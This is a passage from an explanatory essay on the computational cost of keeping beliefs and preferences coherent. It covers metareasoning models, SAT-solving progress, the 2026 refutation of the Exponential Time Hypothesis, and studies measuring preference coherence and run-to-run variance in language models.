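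Lin's approximate method is myopic too, but it re-estimates the value of further thinking at every step, so the agent can go on thinking later. In experiments, it worked best where good metareasoning could help most. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) also reports that myopic metareasoning has outperformed planning without metareasoning.

An agent can also learn what to compute. *Learning to select computations* (2017) describes reasoning as a Markov decision process whose states are the agent's beliefs and whose actions are computations, each with a cost. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2018) trained a method on such problems and found that it was nearly optimal at deciding when to stop, how to divide computation among options, and how to plan. It was also useful in an emergency management scenario, even after they counted the time spent on metareasoning.

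### Charging, limiting and penalizing

Theorists have modeled the limits on computation in several ways, which suit different agents. In the model of Halpern and colleagues, an agent chooses a program, and the agent's utility depends on both the result and the program's complexity, which can be its running time, its memory use or even how hard it is to think of. The agent may not know how long a program will take or whether its answer will be right, so it has credences about both. It can even give some credence to mathematical impossibilities, such as a composite number being prime. The break-even rule is a simple model of this type, and it fits agents that can buy more computing time.

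Other models limit memory but not computation. They usually represent the agent as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that moves between them as signals arrive. Suppose an automaton has states numbered 1 to 5 and starts at 3. It moves up one state for each good signal and down one for each bad signal, but cannot go above 5 or below 1. Three good signals followed by two bad ones leave it at 3, but two bad signals followed by three good ones leave it at 4. A Bayesian who treated the signals as independent and equally strong would reach the same credence in both cases. The automaton's incoherence comes from its lack of memory, so a consistency check would not help unless the automaton also had somewhere to store earlier signals. Halpern and colleagues constructed simple automata for a world that changes occasionally, and proved that the automata's performance approaches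 the optimum as the number of states grows, provided changes are rare enough.

Ortega and colleagues penalize departures from a default policy. If Q(x) is the probability of choosing option x by default and P(x) is the probability after deliberation, the agent maximizes

Σ P(x)U(x) − (1/α) Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

The first sum is expected utility, and the second measures how far the agent has moved from its default. A larger α reduces the penalty for moving away from the default. The solution multiplies each default probability by e^(αU(x)) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose an agent runs a certain check 10% of the time by default, and running it gains 0.6 on average. The agent then runs the check 17% of the time when α is 1, 69% of the time when α is 5, and almost always when α is 20.

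This model is easy to work with because a single number represents all the agent's limits. But the penalty depends on how much the agent's choices change, which can differ greatly from how much it computes. If a consistency check runs for a year, finds nothing, and leaves every choice unchanged, the penalty is zero. A model that penalizes time is more informative for deciding whether to run a check.

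### Language models that choose how long to reason

Many language models write out intermediate steps before answering, and each step takes computation. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies Russell and Wefald's theory to these models. In principle, a model should keep reasoning only while the expected improvement in its answer justifies the extra computation.

Developers can train a model to check its answers only when doing so is worthwhile by rewarding right answers and subtracting a penalty for each token, a word or piece of a word. Suppose the reward for a right answer is 1 and the penalty is 0.0001 per token. A check that uses another 1,000 tokens then carries a penalty of 0.1, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of being right by more than ten percentage points. A model that is already right 95% of the time on some kind of question can gain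 at most five points, so it should answer without checking. If it is right half the time and a check would raise this to 70%, it should check. To learn this policy, the model must be able to tell the two kinds of question apart before it checks. If it can't, training can only teach it to check always, never or at random. The penalty per token also has to reflect how much harm a mistake would do to the user, because a penalty suited to casual questions would discourage worthwhile checks in medicine or law.

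## Whether more computing power will make coherence affordable

As computing gets cheaper, a check that is not worth running today may be worth running in a few years. But faster hardware alone does little for the hardest problems. With exhaustive search, each doubling in speed lets an agent handle one more basic sentence, so a computer a million times as fast can handle only about 20 more.

Better methods raise the limit further. John Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, describes an algorithm that Monien and Speckenmeyer published in 1985 for 3-SAT, the satisfiability problem with at most three literals per clause. Roughly, the algorithm looks for a clause that earlier choices have cut down to two literals, such as "p or q", and tries two cases, one where p is true and one where p is false and q is true. The first case settles one sentence and the second settles two.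 The work for n sentences is therefore the work for n − 1 plus the work for n − 2, as in the Fibonacci sequence, and it grows as 1.618ⁿ instead of 2ⁿ. Gaspers (2019), in *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, lists the fastest methods known at the time. The table shows roughly how many sentences each method can handle in a day, even in the worst case, at a billion steps a second.

| Method | Steps | Sentences in a day | On a machine a million times as fast |
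|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | 2ⁿ | 46 | 66 |
| Monien and Speckenmeyer, 1985 | 1.618ⁿ | 66 | 95 |
| Best without random choices, 2019 | 1.328ⁿ | 113 | 161 |
| Best with random choices, 2019 | 1.307ⁿ | 119 | 171 |
| A polynomial method, if one existed | n³ | 44,000 | 4.4 million |

The faster machine adds a fixed number of sentences to what any of the exponential methods can handle, but it multiplies the number the polynomial method can handle by 100.

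### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The exponential running times in the table all have the form 2ᵟⁿ, where δ is 1 for exhaustive search, 0.69 for the 1985 algorithm and 0.39 for the fastest method of 2019. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Impagliazzo and Paturi (2001) defined in these terms, is that δ cannot get arbitrarily close to 0 for 3-SAT. A stronger version adds that δ approaches 1 as clauses get longer, which would make exhaustive search nearly optimal for very long clauses.

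In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted both versions. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of its algorithm on October 16 with no human input, writing 14 million tokens in the process. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm works for any fixed clause length. Its running time is about 2 to the power of

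n × log(log n) / √(log n)

apart from a constant factor in the exponent and a polynomial factor in front.

The fraction that multiplies n falls towards 0 as n grows, so the algorithm eventually runs faster than 2ᵟⁿ for every δ above 0. But the fraction falls slowly. If the constant is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the fraction is still 1 when n is 65,536, so the algorithm is no faster than exhaustive search at that size. The fraction reaches 0.75 when n is 2⁶⁴ and 0.5 when n is 2²⁵⁶.

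Both companies' algorithms also count the solutions, which is what an agent needs for computing credences when it treats all combinations as equally likely.

In practice, however, the result doesn't speed up either task. Szeider calculated from OpenAI's own parameters, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, that the version with the running time above tries every combination on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. The algorithm is therefore an exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory.

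Simpler versions of the proof appeared within days. Cook quotes one by Shiva Kintali, which gives an algorithm for any chosen δ. If δ is 0.01, a millionfold gain in speed would add about 2,000 sentences instead of 20. But the running time also includes a constant and a power of the input size that depend on δ, and these could cancel the advantage on every input of realistic size.

The refutation matters more for theory. For example, Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag's proof that fast updating in Bayesian networks requires small treewidth no longer holds, because it assumed the hypothesis. Lance Fortnow points out in the same post on Computational Complexity that results like this may still be true, since disproving an assumption does not disprove its consequences.

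Fortnow also explains that the algorithm does not speed up every problem in NP, because translating a problem into 3-SAT can greatly increase the number of variables. For example, to describe a ranking of 50 options, an agent needs a yes-or-no sentence for each of the 1,225 pairs. Even with δ at 0.05, an algorithm for 3-SAT would take about 2⁶¹ steps, while the direct method considers roughly 2⁵⁰ subsets. Fortnow says the new algorithm gives no improvement for the travelling salesman problem or Subset Sum (whether some of a list of numbers add up to a given total). Subset Sum is closely related to the knapsack problem of choosing which consistency checks to run.

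P versus NP is still open, so a polynomial-time method for checking consistency remains possible in principle. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that settling the question will take new techniques that AI won't find on its own. Such predictions can fail quickly. According to the same blog's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), one of its two writers expected in January 2026 that the Unique Games Conjecture would take another 10 to 20 years to prove, but OpenAI's model proved it the same year. Even a proof that P equals NP might not make coherence practical to enforce, because a polynomial-time method can be as impractical as the new algorithm for 3-SAT.

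### What solvers can do now

Fortnow also predicts that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, the standard method in practical SAT solvers. The solver guesses the truth value of one sentence at a time and works out what follows. When it reaches a contradiction, it finds the guesses responsible and records a clause that rules out that combination.

The three beliefs about the party together require that exactly one person in each pair of Ann, Bob and Carl went. If the solver guesses that Ann went, it infers that Bob and Carl both stayed home, which contradicts the belief about Bob and Carl. It records that Ann did not go and infers that Bob and Carl both went, which contradicts the same belief, so the three beliefs are inconsistent. Even if the solver has already guessed the values of 57 unrelated sentences, the recorded clause mentions only Ann, so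 the solver doesn't have to repeat the work for the other 2⁵⁷ − 1 combinations of those values.

Researchers compare solvers at an annual competition on problems chosen to be challenging. In 2025 the best solver running on a single processor core solved 327 of 400 problems within 5,000 seconds each (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, *The Results of SAT Competition 2025*, 2025). The 2026 competition used a new set of problems, and its results appear in *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by SAtRes, a research group that develops solvers.

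| Processor cores | Time limit per problem | Total core time per problem | Problems solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 seconds | 5,000 seconds | 276 |
| 32 | 1,000 seconds | 32,000 seconds | 300 |
| 800 | 200 seconds | 160,000 seconds | 301 |

The largest system had 32 times as much core time as the single-core winner but solved only 9% more problems. It finished much sooner, which matters to an agent with a deadline. The comparison is rough because the winners ran different software and cores that work together duplicate some effort.

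Better software has helped more. Biere, who develops solvers, ran past winners of the SAT Competition on the same hardware and problems from 2022. A 2016 winner solved 237 problems and a 2021 winner solved 284. The competition's organizers (2026) report that solvers now routinely handle many problems that seemed out of reach a decade ago. Fortnow concludes in *AI and Intro Theory* (Computational Complexity, 2025) that a proof of NP-completeness is now a reason to try other approaches rather than give up on a problem.

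An agent can therefore often check a large set of beliefs for consistency, provided it can list them as clauses. A payroll database can do this, but a language model has no such list, so someone would first have to extract its beliefs with thousands of questions. Mistakes in translating the answers into clauses could then create or hide conflicts. A solver can also run out of memory before it runs out of time. Codel and colleagues report that several solvers crashed in 2025 when they used more than 20 gigabytes, partly because some of the problems were so large.

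An agent that wants to be sure of an inconsistency also has to check the solver's proof. The competition requires these proofs because solvers can have bugs. Codel and colleagues estimate that checking a proof takes about as long as finding it.

### More beliefs and longer plans

A more capable agent can run more checks, but it also has more beliefs to check. The table shows how many sets of beliefs could contain a conflict.

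| Beliefs | Pairs | Sets of three | Sets of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500,000 | 166 million | 41 billion |
| 10,000 | 50 million | 167 billion | 416 trillion |

Suppose an agent has ten times as many beliefs as before and a computer 100 times as fast. It can still compare every pair of beliefs in the same time. But to catch conflicts like the one about the late train, it must compare every set of four, which takes 100 times as long.

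Planning problems grow even faster. In the planning problem with two actions and two observations, each further step multiplies the number of possible histories by four. If a computer considers every history, making it a million times as fast lets it plan only about ten steps further.

These figures assume that any belief can conflict with any other. If the new beliefs form clusters of the same size as the old ones, with few links between clusters, then ten times as many beliefs take only ten times as much work to check, and the agent with the faster computer has plenty of time left over. Whether computing power outpaces the demand for checking therefore depends on how interconnected the agent's beliefs become. Being capable partly means combining facts from different subjects, which the microbiologists failed to do with moulds and bacteria. An agent that does this well makes its clusters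 less separate, so its beliefs take more work to check.

But the agent doesn't need to check everything. By the break-even rule, a check becomes worthwhile when the agent can more easily spare the computation or when more depends on the result. Both are likely as an agent gains computing power and takes on more important tasks, so it should run more checks than before, even if they cover a smaller share of its possible conflicts.

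### Preferences in larger models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested how preferences change with scale in 23 language models. They wrote descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and repeatedly asked each model which of two it preferred. They then picked sets of three outcomes at random and estimated how often the preferences formed a cycle. A model that answered at random would produce a cycle 25% of the time. In the largest models, the rate was below 1%.

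Larger models also came closer to maximizing expected utility. The value they placed on a lottery, such as a 50% chance of $100, was closer to the probability-weighted average value of its outcomes.

Because 500 outcomes form about 20.7 million sets of three, even a cycle rate of 0.5% would mean about 100,000 cycles. Mazeika and colleagues also combined each model's answers across both orders of the options, so a model that always chose the first option listed would look indifferent, although its individual answers would contradict each other. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest measured utility only a little over 60% of the time.

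The models probably became more coherent without looking for cycles in their preferences. An agent that scores each option and picks the higher one never has cyclic preferences, and it needs only 500 scores to settle all 124,750 pairs. Avoiding cycles this way takes much less computation than finding and repairing them. Mazeika and colleagues found evidence of such scores inside the models. They could predict a model's utility for an outcome from its internal activity, and did so more accurately for larger models.

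Scale did not improve every kind of coherence. When Mazeika and colleagues offered models $1,000 now or a different amount later, larger models' answers fitted hyperbolic discounting better and geometric discounting worse. Suppose an agent discounts hyperbolically by dividing a reward n months away by 1 + 0.1n. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,080 in a month, because the later payment is worth only $982 to it. But if the same payments are 12 and 13 months away, they are worth $455 and $470, so it plans to wait for the larger one. A year later, it prefers the immediate $1,000 again. Lattimore and Hutter proved that geometric discounting rules out such reversals.

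### Variation between runs

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) use "incoherence" in a different sense in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and divided their errors into bias and variance. Bias is the error in a model's average answer, and variance is how much its answers differ from one run to the next. They define error-incoherence as the share of the total error that comes from variance.

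A model that always assigns probability 0.6 to rain and 0.5 to no rain violates the probability axioms, but it has no error-incoherence because its answers never change. A model that assigns 0.9 and 0.1 in one run and 0.1 and 0.9 in the next has high error-incoherence, although its credences obey the axioms each time. Both kinds of incoherence can arise together in long tasks, where an agent that answers the same question differently at the start and the end may act on contradictory beliefs.

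Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. This was partly because harder questions take longer. But even on the same question, variance accounted for a larger share of the errors in runs with longer reasoning, while accuracy was about the same.

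Among the Qwen3 models, larger ones had lower error-incoherence on easy questions and the same or higher on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Error-incoherence is the share of error due to variance, so it can rise even when both bias and variance fall. Suppose a small model's error of 0.40 consists of 0.30 from bias and 0.10 from variance, and a large model's error of 0.10 consists of 0.05 from each. The large model has half the variance, but its error-incoherence is 50% instead of 25%. A higher figure therefore means that a smaller share of the larger model's error is systematic, not that the model behaves more erratically.

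Computing power can reduce this kind of inconsistency. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers. Averaging five answers from the large model in the example would cut its variance from 0.05 to 0.01 and its error-incoherence from 50% to 17%, using five times the computation. Letting models reason for longer also helped slightly in most cases. But an agent can't average actions it can't undo, such as sending a payment. Small variations also accumulate over a long task unless something corrects them.

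Hägele and colleagues suggest that inconsistency may persist in more capable systems because they have more possible states and actions, and very few possible systems consistently pursue one goal. This argument is weak by itself, because training reliably produces systems that write grammatical sentences, even though very few possible systems do. They also report a survey in which people judged more intelligent entities to be less coherent. This is weak evidence too, since more capable entities do more things and give observers more chances to notice contradictions.

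Much more capable models have since replaced those used in both studies, so the trends are more informative than the exact rates. Other tests show no single trend either. o4-mini found far more of the contradictions in the map descriptions than GPT-4o did, but o1-mini, another reasoning model, often gave forecasts whose probabilities did not add up.

### Does strong optimization remove incoherence?

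An agent might become coherent without checking itself if training removes the habits that lead to losses. *Agency and Coherence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI. An agent trades five apples for something on Monday, trades that for two oranges on Tuesday, and then trades the oranges for four apples. Training that rewards having more apples will discourage this sequence, even though the agent never compares Monday's trade with Tuesday's. Yudkowsky argues that many such corrections make an agent behave approximately as if it maximized a utility function.

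The post extends the argument to a population of agents with random reflexes. Agents that keep undoing their own work achieve less and leave fewer copies. Once coherent agents are common, they also exploit the incoherent ones, which increases the pressure toward coherence. Models that train alone face less of this pressure, but according to the post, it should still add up over enough training.

On this view, incoherence should be hardest to find in the most heavily trained systems, because training has already removed whatever reduced their reward. The fall in preference cycles fits this prediction, but the trend toward hyperbolic discounting does not.

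A commenter on the post objects that coherence can take too long. Suppose a coherent agent needs one unit of time per step, while a rival needs 0.99 units but makes an incoherent choice on 1% of its steps. If a single incoherent choice loses the race, the rival has a better than even chance of winning when the race is at most 68 steps long. To have the same chance over 10,000 steps, it would need an error rate below about 0.007%. Agents that make longer plans therefore have more reason to be coherent.

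The result also depends on how much damage a mistake does. If the faster agent only has to repeat the failed step, each completed step takes it 0.99/0.99 = 1 unit on average, and the two agents tie at any length. Training would then not favor the coherent one. More generally, training removes only incoherence that lowers the reward. A model that receives a separate reward for each answer may never lose reward by contradicting itself across conversations. And if an incoherent rule works better than any coherent one the agent could run, training will favor the incoherent rule.

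The commenter accepts that the argument from speed fails once a coherent agent is there to exploit an incoherent agent's mistakes. An agent that assigns a credence of 0.1 to each possible value of a distant digit of π is safe from exploitation only while its opponents can't compute the digit either. If everyone's computers become faster, the agent can remove more of its incoherence, but its opponents can also find more of what remains.
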